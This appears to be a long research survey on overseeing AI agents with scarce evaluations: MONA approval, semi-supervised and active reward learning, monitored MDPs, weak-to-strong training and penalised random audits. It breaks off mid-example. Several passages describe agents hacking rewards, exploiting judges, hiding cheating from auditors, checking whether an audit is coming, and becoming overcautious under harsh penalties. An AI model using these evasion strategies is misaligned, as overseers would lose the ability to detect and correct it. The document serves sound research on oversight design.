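MONA's protection depends on keeping observed outcomes out of the approval. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a separate, unchanging model made after reading the summary. The agent still optimised only one step, but it learned to write summaries that swayed the other model, and nationality affected the decisions again.

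The table shows the options they describe, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Basis for approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task after this action | Excludes plans the overseer could not carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes actions whose value the overseer cannot see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Forecasters may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
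| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| The overseer waits for the real outcome | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be right in many cases. They also argue against other researchers' proposal to make flattery less rewarding by showing raters simulated outcomes. Flattery is a single-step problem, and they would rather address it by improving the overseer's judgement than risk bringing back multi-step hacking.

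Filan pointed out that partial foresight can be worse than none. The agent gets no approval for starting a cheating plan if the overseer doesn't foresee the payoff, or foresees both the payoff and the cheating. But an overseer who foresees only the payoff might approve the plan, for example by correctly predicting that a new corporate structure will be profitable without noticing that the profits depend on something shady. Lindner thought this was unlikely when a person imagines the consequences, but agreed that it could happen with a prediction market.

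Most overseers would also need a model to predict their approval, since they could not rate every step. Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox by training one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict reward hacking. The difference between their predictions served as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

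That run lasted 1,536 training steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at the task may also lack the skill to cheat. With longer training, it could become more useful or learn to exploit the classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show whether learned approval is safe.

### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent can outperform the overseer whose forecasts it uses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match the expert's reward. If the forecasts assume optimal play after each action, MONA finds the best policy.

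The overseer's forecasts are imperfect, so MONA will usually earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for MONA to learn AlphaGo's Move 37, because the move's value surprised even top players.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less sure. Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's opponent, did not dismiss the move, and commentators soon began to see its point. People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur, to quantify how much performance is lost by rewarding approval. Lindner was optimistic for a similar reason. He had often read excellent research proposals that he would not have come up with himself.

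Collecting approval for every step also takes a lot of resources. Lindner thought this would probably outweigh any computation saved by ignoring later rewards, though in some experiments MONA helped agents find good first steps sooner. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for agents whose reward hacking people can no longer reliably detect. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they would first try better monitoring.

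Designers can recover some performance by counting rewards from the next few steps, or by making each step longer. Lindner gives the example of judging an agent's approach after an hour instead of its finished work after a day. A longer horizon usually makes the agent more capable and multi-step hacking more likely, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues construct a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

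Lindner's rule is to choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not recover from. More capable agents can do more damage in a single step, so their steps have to be shorter. Nobody yet knows how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent, or how much useful work it could still learn to do.

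## Learning when good evaluations are scarce

An overseer who has to approve every step of an agent's work, as MONA requires, will soon run out of time. Carefully scoring whole episodes also takes too long, since an agent may go through millions of them in training. To address this, Christiano proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only some episodes but must do well on all of them. On the unscored episodes, doing well means acting so that the overseer would have given a high reward.

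In one form of the problem, the overseer scores randomly chosen episodes; in the other, the agent asks for a score when it expects to learn something from it. In both, the agent can also learn from unscored episodes how its environment works and what its actions lead to.

### What a label costs

Christiano proposed measuring the resources used in training by N + 1000F, where N is the number of episodes the agent completes and F is the number the overseer scores, so one evaluation counts as much as a thousand episodes. An agent that sees fewer rewards usually needs more episodes, as in these three invented training runs.

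| Training run | Episodes, N | Evaluations, F | N + 1000F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer scores every episode | 1 million | 1 million | 1,001 million |
| Overseer scores one in 1,000 | 2 million | 2,000 | 4 million |
| Overseer scores one in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 | 10.1 million |

Compared with scoring every episode, scoring one in 1,000 cuts the resources needed for training by a factor of about 250, even though the agent needs twice as many episodes. Scoring only one in 100,000 takes more resources than scoring one in 1,000. It saves another 1,900 evaluations, equivalent to 1.9 million episodes, but the agent needs 8 million more episodes.

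Cost similarly limits how often designers can use an overseer that is an AI system or a team of them. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the agent and scores a share p of the episodes, the average cost per episode is 1 + 10p times the cost of running the agent alone. Scoring every episode makes training 11 times as expensive, scoring one in ten doubles the cost, and scoring one in a hundred adds 10%. Christiano told Dai that such an overseer should score fewer than one episode in ten. An overseer who knows everything the agent knows will probably cost more to run than the agent, so keeping training competitive depends on scoring only a small share of episodes.

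Dai doubted that making labels easy to obtain would be enough. An agent trained on a simple reward formula can learn the formula and check many possible actions against it. If the agent is instead trained by an overseer that uses ten times as much computation as it does, it can learn only a rough model of that overseer, and each check takes longer. This agent might end up less capable even if producing the labels took no computation. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning altogether.

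### A button as evidence

Many tasks come with signals of success that are easy to collect. For example, a user might press a button whenever a household robot has pleased them. Using the button press as the reward could spare the overseer a lot of work, but the robot would then get the most reward by getting the button pressed as often as possible, whether by doing good work, pestering the user or pressing the button itself.

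In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the button press is only an observation, and the overseer's considered evaluation still defines the reward. Suppose the overseer scores 100 episodes, with an average of 0.9 when the user pressed the button and 0 when the agent did. The agent can learn that a press by the user is good evidence of a high reward and that its own press is not. It can then use the user's presses to learn from thousands of episodes that nobody scored, and it gains nothing by pressing the button itself.

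This works only if the overseer scores some episodes in which the robot presses the button. Otherwise, the robot has to guess whether those presses count.

### Reviewing a random sample

Developers usually train a system on labeled examples and then deploy it, but a pattern that held in the examples may fail in use. Christiano's Arbital note *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes an alternative called counterfactual oversight. The overseer reviews a random sample of the decisions the agent actually makes, and the agent keeps learning from the results. The agent tries to do what the overseer would rate highly, even though the overseer never reviews most of its decisions.

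The overseer should review a random selection of the agent's decisions, chosen only after the agent has made them. If the agent cannot predict which decisions will be reviewed, it cannot behave well only on those. The reviewed decisions are also a representative sample of all its decisions, so training cannot differ noticeably from use. Christiano expected most projects to manage with something less strict. The method was valuable because it showed that a solution requiring fairly few resources exists even for very capable systems.

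Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions and the overseer reviews each with a probability of 1%. If 2,000 of the decisions are bad, the overseer will see about 20 of them, and the chance of seeing none is below one in a hundred million. If only 10 are bad, the overseer will miss all of them 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). Random review therefore finds common faults easily, but rare ones call for penalties attached to the audits or separate precautions against disasters. Random review also doesn't help an overseer who cannot recognise a fault, such as one who can't tell that a story is copied and so approves it whenever it is sampled.

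In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai regarded counterfactual oversight as the same idea as a counterfactual oracle, applied to a system that imitates a human overseer. A counterfactual oracle is an AI system that answers questions and learns only from randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer. If people did read the answers in those episodes, the oracle might learn to make predictions that come true because people believe them, such as a forecast of a bank run.

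### Estimating the missing rewards

The simplest way to learn from a random sample of scores is to scale them up. If the overseer scores a share p of the episodes, the designers can multiply each score r by 1/p and give every other episode a reward of 0. Each episode's expected reward is still r, but its standard deviation is r√((1 − p)/p), or about ten times r when p is 0.01. An agent would learn very slowly from such a noisy signal.

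Designers therefore usually train a second model on the scored episodes to estimate the reward of the rest. The agent can then learn from every episode, but it can also learn to exploit the estimator's errors. Random scores make a correction possible. Let r̂ be the estimate. The agent receives r̂ on every episode, and on the scored ones it also receives (r − r̂)/p. The average is

r̂ + p × (r − r̂)/p = r,

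so the estimator's errors cancel out on average, however large they are. When p is 0.01, the noise is about ten times the error in the estimate, where before it was ten times the reward. An accurate estimator therefore makes learning much faster, and a poor one makes it slow without biasing it. The correction does not cover any kind of episode that the overseer has no chance of scoring.

Early experiments used estimators without this correction. In 2016, Chelsea Finn and colleagues studied simulated robots that received rewards in some settings but not in others. The robots inferred the goal from their successful behaviour in the settings with rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and others trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People without special expertise compared pairs of short clips, and a model trained to predict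 their choices supplied the reward. The agents learned complex tasks from feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. However, the overseers had enough skill to judge these tasks by watching, and lacked only the time to give more feedback.

### Paying to see a reward

An overseer may get more from a limited number of evaluations by carefully choosing which cases to evaluate. *Efficient feedback*, another of Christiano's notes on Arbital, recommends concentrating human input on the cases most likely to be informative. The agent then has to weigh what it would learn from a score against the human effort needed to provide one.

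Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a cost, c. In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly between a few options, each with an unknown average reward. Its regret is what it loses compared with always choosing the best option without asking:

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent accepted a penalty to see that reward and 0 if it did not.

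In the worst case, this regret grows as n^(2/3), where n is the number of rounds. It grows as n^(1/2) when observing rewards carries no penalty. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these rates give regrets of roughly 10,000 and 1,000, respectively.

The difference comes from options of nearly equal value. If their averages differ by Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² observations to tell them apart. When observing rewards is free, each try of the worse option loses only Δ, so the total loss from learning is about Δ × 1/Δ² = 1/Δ. With a fee of c per observation, it is about c/Δ². An agent that doesn't learn and guesses wrong loses nΔ over n tries. The worst case is the Δ at which learning and guessing wrong lose the same amount. Setting 1/Δ equal to nΔ gives a loss of n^(1/2), and setting c/Δ² equal to nΔ gives c^(1/3) × n^(2/3).

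Krueger and colleagues show that the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good, because information becomes less useful as the agent has fewer rounds left to use it. An agent that considers only one question at a time will stop too early, since one more observation rarely changes which option looks best. Their method instead estimates how many observations in a row, m, it would take to change which option looks best. The agent asks if cm is less than α times the loss it expects from settling on its current choice, where c is the amount deducted from its reward for each observation and α controls how readily it asks.

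For example, if c is 2, m is 30 and α is 1, the agent keeps asking as long as it expects to lose more than 60 by settling. In tests with fees of 2 and 50, this method came close to the best alternative but never beat it, though it adapted better than the others when the fee changed.

An agent that takes several steps can also save evaluations by not requesting them for states it cannot avoid. For example, a chess program does not need to know the value of the starting position, because every game begins there.

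The advice to stop asking for evaluations assumes that the options stay the same. An agent in training keeps trying new behaviour, so its overseer has a reason to keep evaluating it. The agent also asks mostly about unusual cases, which gives the overseer a skewed impression of its work. To know how well the agent is doing, the overseer still needs to evaluate a random sample of that work.

### Choosing which answers to compare

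Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide which pairs of answers to show to raters. In 2017, researchers training agents from clips already asked people about cases where several reward models disagreed. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (2019), a master's dissertation, describes that approach's results as mixed.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) learned much more from human feedback. Their agent, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. A reward model with 100 variants of its final layers then predicted which answer in each pair a rater would choose. The researchers sent the rater the pair on which the variants disagreed most.

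Disagreement among the variants is different from a shared prediction that the choice is close. If all 100 variants give the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, they all predict no clear preference, and asking the rater would provide little information. If half of them give it 90% and the other half 10%, the rater's choice will show which half is closer to the truth. In one case, the task was to classify a remark about drinking water as positive or negative, and the method chose to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

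Asghari and colleagues updated the agent and the reward model as comparisons came in, whereas the conventional method collected them all from the original model before training. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their agent matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. Updating during collection produced much of the gain even when the researchers chose pairs at random. Extrapolating from both methods' results, they projected that their agent would eventually need only a million comparisons to match a conventionally trained agent with a billion.

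A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the agent, simulated the raters and also judged the final results. The experiment therefore shows how to use a capable overseer's time well, but not whether the method would work with an overseer who makes systematic mistakes, or whether the agent would learn those mistakes ten times as fast.

### Rewards that may never appear

Sometimes no score is available at all, for example because the supervisor has gone home for the evening or the sensors cover only part of a building. Researchers model such cases as monitored Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The monitored version adds a monitor, which shows the agent either its true reward or a blank, written ⊥. The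 agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by switching on a camera, and monitoring may carry its own penalty.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) distinguishes hidden rewards from sparse ones. In a game with sparse rewards, such as one that gives points only at the end, the agent sees a reward of zero after every earlier move. The agent does not see a hidden reward, which could have any value and still counts towards its total.

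How hard a problem is depends on which reward functions the agent cannot tell apart. The problem is solvable if some policy is optimal under all of them. It is hopeless if every policy is optimal under at least one of them, as when the agent never sees rewards.

In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) give an example of an unsolvable problem. An agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach either a snake or a treasure chest, but it can never see what happened on the left. Suppose the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. The agent cannot find the best policy, but it can assume the worst about every reward it can never see and do as well as possible under that assumption. Kazemipour and colleagues call the resulting policy minimax-optimal. Here, the agent takes the gold, even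 if the treasure is on the left.

An agent that assumes the worst too early will never discover rewards that are hard, but not impossible, to see. The paper's method therefore alternates between episodes in which the agent looks for rewards it has not yet seen and episodes in which it tries to earn as much as possible while assuming the worst about those still unseen. In practice, the number of search episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes. With a base-2 logarithm, about 10 of the first thousand episodes and 20 of the first million are search episodes.

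Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first limit on how long such learning can take. With high probability, the agent is within ε of the minimax-optimal value at all but roughly

|S| |A| H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, leaving out logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, and γ, which is below 1, is the weight on future rewards. The last term, ρ, is the smallest probability, other than zero, with which the monitor reveals a reward. If it falls from 100% to 5%, the limit becomes 20 times as large. By studying a simpler problem, the team also showed that no method could avoid this dependence on 1/ρ.

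The method beat the previous best on 43 of 48 small test problems and matched it on the other five. In one test, the agent had to reach a treasure chest without crossing cells whose rewards of −10 it could never see. The new agent learned to avoid those cells even when the monitor revealed other rewards only 5% of the time, while the older agent kept going back to them. When the designers told the new agent how the monitor worked, it needed 30% fewer steps.

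These guarantees depend on counting how often the agent has tried each action in each state, which is possible only in small environments. They also require a truthful monitor, meaning one that reveals either the correct reward or nothing, but fallible overseers often give a wrong score instead of no score.

### Watering the cactus

Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, study a robot that waters eight plants in a room laid out as a ten-by-ten grid. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The room has more than 10¹⁸ possible states, so the robot has to generalise from the rewards it sees to those it does not.

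In the first experiment, the robot could monitor its reward at any step for a penalty of 0.2. A robot that treated hidden rewards as zero never stopped monitoring. It estimated that watering a dry plant earned 0.8 with monitoring and 0 without it, although the true values were 0.8 and 1. A robot that ignored unmonitored steps learned to monitor whenever it watered. But a robot that used a neural network to estimate the hidden rewards soon stopped monitoring and watered the plants correctly.

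The team then showed the robot its rewards only in the left half of the room. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot can see rules out a penalty for watering plants on the right. Yet a robot with a learned estimator correctly guessed that plants are the same everywhere, and watered them about equally well on both sides.

The guess failed when the researchers put cacti in the right half. The robot lost 1 point for watering a cactus, but it never saw the penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though it could see the difference.

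In the last experiment, the researchers put cacti on the monitored side and new kinds of plant on the unmonitored side. They trained 500 reward estimators from different random starting points. To choose a cautious policy, they repeatedly drew ten of the estimators and improved the robot's average result under the five that rated it worst. The original robot watered one of the new plants about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the monitored side. The cautious robot watered it a fifth as often but watered the ordinary plants slightly more.

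Caution of this kind works when the estimators disagree about unfamiliar things. If all 500 gave the same wrong estimate, the robot would have no reason to hold back. Caution can also do harm, because some of the new plants might have needed water.

### A few good labels or many poor ones

Designers can often replace scarce expert evaluations with plentiful ones of lower quality. Collecting more labels reduces random error but not systematic error. Suppose an expert's scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a less expert judge has the same random error but also overrates flattering answers by 2 points. The average of seven expert scores has a typical error of 5/√7, or about 1.9 points. The average of a million scores from the other judge would still be about 2 points too high for flattering answers, and an agent could learn to exploit that error.

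Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested ways of combining expert feedback with scores from a weaker judge. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, and a copy of the agent's model served as the judge. They trained each agent on the judge's scores, collected new feedback from the expert, updated the judge, and repeated the process.

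The table shows each method's improvement as a fraction of what an agent gained when the expert scored every answer, which took on the order of 100,000 evaluations.

| Source of the reward | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper judge alone | 8% | 39% |
| Cheaper judge with rubrics based on expert feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert labels | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
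| Cheaper judge retrained on expert feedback | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more expert feedback | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

A few thousand good labels helped far more than an unlimited supply of poor ones, but only when the researchers used them to retrain the judge. Adding the expert's advice to the judge's instructions barely improved the stories after the first update and did not improve the research plans.

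The content of the labels also mattered. When the judge learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the agent began to exploit the judge's errors within 200 training steps of every update. Unlike scores, the expert's written comments can explain what was wrong with a story, and a judge that learned from them held up much better, even if it never saw the scores.

Ye and Benton found that choosing informative examples worked no better than choosing at random. They tried the answers on which the cheaper judge was least consistent and those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Their result may differ from that of Asghari and colleagues because they picked only a handful of examples to guide the judge's instructions, while Asghari and colleagues chose thousands of comparisons.

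Ye and Benton also derive a rough condition for when a cheaper judge is useful. For a small training step, the change in the expert's average score is approximately

ΔJ ≈ η × E[R × A],

where R is the expert's score for an answer, A is how far the cheaper judge rates that answer above the average for its prompt, and η is the size of the step. Training therefore helps if the two judges' ratings rise and fall together. In some later rounds, however, the expert's scores fell even though the ratings were still positively correlated. Measuring the correlation accurately took about a thousand expert labels, so designers need part of their budget just to find out whether the cheaper judge is still reliable.

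### Learning from a weaker teacher

In these experiments, the expert was more capable than the agent. If no such expert exists, every label comes from a teacher weaker than the agent. Designers then depend on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a student outperforms the teacher whose labels it was trained on.

Whether a student can outperform its teacher depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. As with reward hacking, predictable errors are the ones that do harm. Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 examples of each of several recognisable types and is wrong at random 40% of the time. About 600 labels of each type will be right, so a student that learns the most common label for each type will be almost perfect. But if the teacher is right about 60% of the types and always wrong about the rest, the student will learn those errors too and do no better than its teacher.

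Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023, using small models to teach larger ones from the GPT-4 family. The students consistently outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, they did better still when the researchers reinforced their confident answers by mixing the teacher's label with the student's own answer rounded to yes or no. For example, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9 and the two have equal weight, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student moves only part of the way towards the teacher's view.

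The results were much weaker for reward models, which matter most for training agents. When the students predicted which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, they usually closed only about a tenth of the gap between the teacher's performance and their own potential. None of the methods the team tried worked well on every task.

The copies of Claude in Anthropic's 2026 study recovered 97% of the gap on the same kind of task, so the poor results of 2023 were not a fixed limit. But those copies could check their methods against the right answers.

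Burns and colleagues also warned that small models may be a poor stand-in for people. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing may predict and copy human mistakes especially easily, so a human teacher's errors could be harder for it to unlearn than a small model's.

A high score on this test also does not make a reward model safe to train against, because the test measures how often the student is right on a fixed set of examples. Training can lead an agent to new answers that the reward model misjudges, and this happened quickly with the judge that learned only from numerical scores. A student that recovered 97% of the performance gap could still give high rewards to the few answers it misjudges.

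### Whether a few evaluations are enough

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had a more basic objection to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. Shah worried that a few evaluations do not contain enough information to narrow down the true reward, in which case designers would need something else even in principle.

Each yes-or-no label can at most halve the number of possible reward functions, so 20 labels can single out one from about a million. If a reward function takes 1,000 bits to describe, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and an agent that starts with no idea which is right needs at least 1,000 labels.

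Language models already know a great deal about what makes a story good or a plan sensible, which is probably why several thousand expert evaluations were enough for Ye and Benton. Written comments also carry far more information than yes-or-no judgments.

The agent also does not need to know the whole reward function, since errors it cannot predict do little harm on average. Removing only the predictable errors is easier than finding the true reward, but it becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable, because an agent that notices more differences between actions needs evaluations that cover more of those differences.

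Shah's objection is strongest when the labels come from a fixed batch or from only part of the agent's work. No number of labels from the left half of the room could have taught the robot about cacti on the right. Ye and Benton's judges also became less reliable as the agent's answers changed and needed new labels to become reliable again.

Continuing to score a random sample of the agent's actions avoids both problems. If an overseer had scored a random one in a hundred of all waterings in the room, the agent would have received its first penalty for watering a cactus after about 100 cactus waterings on average. That delay might be acceptable when the harm is a few overwatered cacti, but some mistakes do lasting harm before the first label arrives.

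## Random audits, penalties and rewards set by a weaker monitor

An overseer that reviews a random sample of an agent's work will see few of its rare faults, but can attach a heavy penalty to those it finds. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders bases the size of that penalty on how likely the overseer is to catch the fault. The overseer only needs a method that exposes bad behaviour with a probability above zero, even if it cannot recognise bad behaviour reliably.

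### Scaling the penalty to the odds

Suppose a forbidden action earns a reward of R when the overseer misses it. With probability p the overseer catches it, and the agent then pays a penalty of F and gets no reward. The action's expected reward is

(1 − p) × R − p × F,

which is negative whenever

F > R × (1 − p)/p.

With a penalty this large, an agent that maximizes expected reward would do nothing, for a reward of 0, rather than take the forbidden action.

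In a small version of the oracle example, a cheating agent could have used any of 256 strings, and the overseer tests one of them at random. Then p = 1/256 and (1 − p)/p = 255, so the penalty F must exceed 255 times the reward. An agent that cheated 256 times would, on average, collect the reward 255 times and incur the penalty once.

The same method works on plagiarism. If the library has 10,000 books and the overseer compares each story with one of them at random, the penalty for a copied story must exceed 9,999 times the reward. With 100 books per story, the penalty need only exceed 99 times the reward. Saunders also suggests inspecting random parts of the agent's memory, in case the misbehaviour leaves a trace there. But if the overseer would not recognise the copying even with the right book open, p = 0 and no penalty is large enough.

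Jeremy Bentham made the same argument about criminal punishment in 1789, and it also applies to data audits. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) calculates that the penalty must be at least 9 times the gain from cheating if auditors check 10% of items, and 19 times if they check 5%. These figures assume a single random draw. A cheater who could secretly make five draws and keep one that missed the bad item would be caught only if all five selected it. At a 10% audit rate, that chance is one in 100,000, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

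### Penalties that training does not pass on

The derivation assumes that the agent knows its expected reward, but an agent trained by trial and error learns only from the rewards it has received. At p = 1/256, an agent that cheats 100 times has a 68% chance of never being caught, and each undetected attempt makes it more likely to cheat again. When the agent is penalized, the size of the penalty can disrupt learning, just as a rare $10,000 decision can.

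Saunders avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can correctly model how the overseer sets rewards. A capable agent might work out the expected penalty without ever being penalized. Designers could also show the agent invented examples of cheating, each with the average reward it would earn. But ordinary training does neither, and recent experiments suggest that the difference matters.

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a flawed reward model and audited a random share of its answers with more accurate models. An audited answer received the accurate score, minus a fine that grew with how much the flawed model had overrated it. They varied the audit rate and the fine together, keeping their product constant, so an agent that responded only to expected penalties would behave the same way in every version.

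| Audit rate | Multiplier on the fine | How often judges preferred the trained model to the original |
|---|---|---|
| No audits | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits clearly helped, while rare severe ones were barely better than none. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because with rare audits a few heavily fined answers dominated each update to the model. Rare audits did halve the share of the model's apparent improvement that came from exploiting errors in the reward, from 41% to 20%, but the answers did not get much better.

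Other training methods have the opposite problem: they prevent a large penalty from having a large effect. GRPO does this by dividing rewards by the standard deviation of their group. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that, however harsh the penalty, the advantage of one punished answer in a group of K cannot fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16.

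Suppose that one of the 16 answers cheats its way past the tests and the other 15 fail honestly. If the overseer misses the cheat, the cheating answer's advantage is +3.75. If the overseer catches it and scores it below the honest failures, its advantage is −3.75, regardless of the size of the penalty. Training therefore discourages this kind of cheating only if the overseer catches it more than half the time. If the probability of catching it were p = 1/256, training would encourage the cheat 255 times for every time it discouraged the cheat, and raising the penalty would not help.

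Li and colleagues tested random audits on a model that had already begun to cheat on programming problems. A passing answer earned 3.5 points and an honest failure earned 0.5. In one experiment, they audited a third of the passing answers and gave each cheat they caught −2.5 points. In the last ten training steps, between 46% and 56% of the model's answers were cheats, compared with 53% without audits.

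Saunders's formula predicts this failure, because cheating still earned about 1.5 points on average. A harsher version, with audits of 40% of passing answers and a penalty of −11.5, is a better test of the formula. Cheating then earned 0.4 × (−11.5) + 0.6 × 3.5 = −2.5 points on average, far less than an honest failure. Yet cheating persisted in both runs when the researchers audited whole groups of answers at a time. When they audited answers individually, it stopped in one run but rose to 13.7% in the other.

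In a second environment, where the model solved arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues scaled the penalty in inverse proportion to the audit rate, much as Saunders recommends. Cheating remained at 19% when training divided rewards by their standard deviation and fell below 1% when it did not. So the formula can work if the training method preserves the penalty's size. The noise still did some harm, and these models scored 6 to 12 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with the team's preferred method.

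That method first audits the groups with the fewest passing answers, because training reinforces a missed cheat most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. On the programming problems, it nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps and used roughly half as many audits as random selection. It failed when it could audit only a tenth of passing answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) similarly concludes from theory that partial audits reduce cheating if the correction they supply outweighs the flawed reward's pressure to cheat.

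In the experiments by Wang's team and Li's team, the auditor was more accurate than the reward it corrected. An overseer less capable than the agent may not have such an auditor, even for occasional audits.

### An agent that is unsure of the rules

A huge penalty can also distort the behaviour of an agent that is trying to obey. Saunders imagines an agent choosing whether to write about Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. The agent has not read the whole library, so it might plagiarise somebody's argument by accident.

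Suppose the overseer again checks one of 10,000 books at random, and the penalty is 10,000 times the reward for an essay. Each book that the essay resembles then adds the reward for one essay to the expected penalty. If the agent estimates a 5% chance that its essay on Shakespeare will resemble 20 books, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1 times the reward, which cancels the reward. An essay on the blog post, with a 5% chance of resembling one book, has an expected penalty of only 0.05 times the reward. The agent therefore writes about the blog post, even if the user would much rather read about Shakespeare.

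The agent also has a reason to choose actions whose faults, if any, are hard to find. Saunders proposes adjusting the penalty to the particular fault. An essay that resembles 20 books is 20 times as easy to catch as one that resembles a single book, so the penalty should be a twentieth as large. The expected penalty then depends only on how likely the essay is to break the rule, as the designers intended.

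To set the penalty this way, the overseer has to know how likely it was to catch the fault. Saunders calls this unrealistic and suggests using a low estimate of the probability. The penalty is then at least as large as it needs to be, so the agent still avoids anything it knows the overseer has forbidden, but some of the excessive caution returns.

False alarms do similar damage. If the penalty is 255 times the reward and the overseer wrongly punishes one honest action in 256, honest work earns nothing on average, the same as cheating. Hochberg (2026) derives the general condition in *Fixed or just hidden?*. When concealed cheating would otherwise earn more than honest work, a penalty can stop it only if the monitor flags cheating more often than honest behaviour, so a monitor that rarely catches cheating must raise false alarms even more rarely.

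### When rare audits deter every agent

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden start from the theory of law enforcement, in which heavy fines can replace frequent inspections. This substitution has limits with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth. An AI agent's developer writes its reward and can make the penalty as large as they like. Gans and Holden ask what still limits the developer when agents understand the audit rules and can hide what they do.

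Researchers find that rare random audits can deter every type of agent, however much it stands to gain, under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive the agent's attempts to conceal it, the agent must not be able to learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the overseer must be able to impose a penalty greater than the loss of the task's reward.

The condition about evidence matters because the agent can choose how thoroughly to hide its cheating. For each way of cheating, the audit rate has to be at least the net gain divided by the penalty times the chance that an audit exposes it. The table gives three invented cases with a penalty of 100.

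| Way of cheating | Gain, minus the cost of hiding | Chance that an audit exposes it | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 1.0 | 100% | 1% |
| Partly hidden | 0.8 | 10% | 8% |
| All evidence erased | 0.1 | 0% | No rate is enough |

The agent will choose whichever way gives it the most reward, so the developer has to plan for the highest rate in the last column. If an agent gains more by cheating than it loses by erasing the evidence, neither a larger penalty nor more audits will stop it. The developer then has to protect the evidence better, make concealment harder or reduce the gain from cheating.

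An agent can also defeat large penalties by checking in advance whether an audit is coming. Suppose cheating gains 1 point, checking loses 0.3 points, and audits occur with probability p. An agent that always checks and cheats only when no audit is coming has an expected gain of (1 − p) − 0.3. This is positive whenever the audit rate is below 70%, however large the penalty, because the agent is never caught. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to this strategy.

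An agent can also learn a fixed rule for choosing what to audit. Wang and colleagues audited every answer whose score looked suspicious beyond a set threshold. During training, about 3.7% more answers than expected had scores just below that threshold. Random audits produced almost no such excess, but the difference between the two methods was small and could have been due to chance.

More auditing can also make the remaining cheats harder to catch. Suppose one agent would gain 1.2 points by cheating and another would gain 4, and the penalty for being caught is 5. Hiding a cheat loses the agent 1 point and reduces an audit's chance of exposing the cheat from 100% to 20%. If the overseer audits 20% of actions, open cheating has an expected penalty of 1 point. Hiding would reduce that penalty by 0.8, which is less than the 1 point it loses, so both agents cheat openly and the overseer catches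 each of them 20% of the time.

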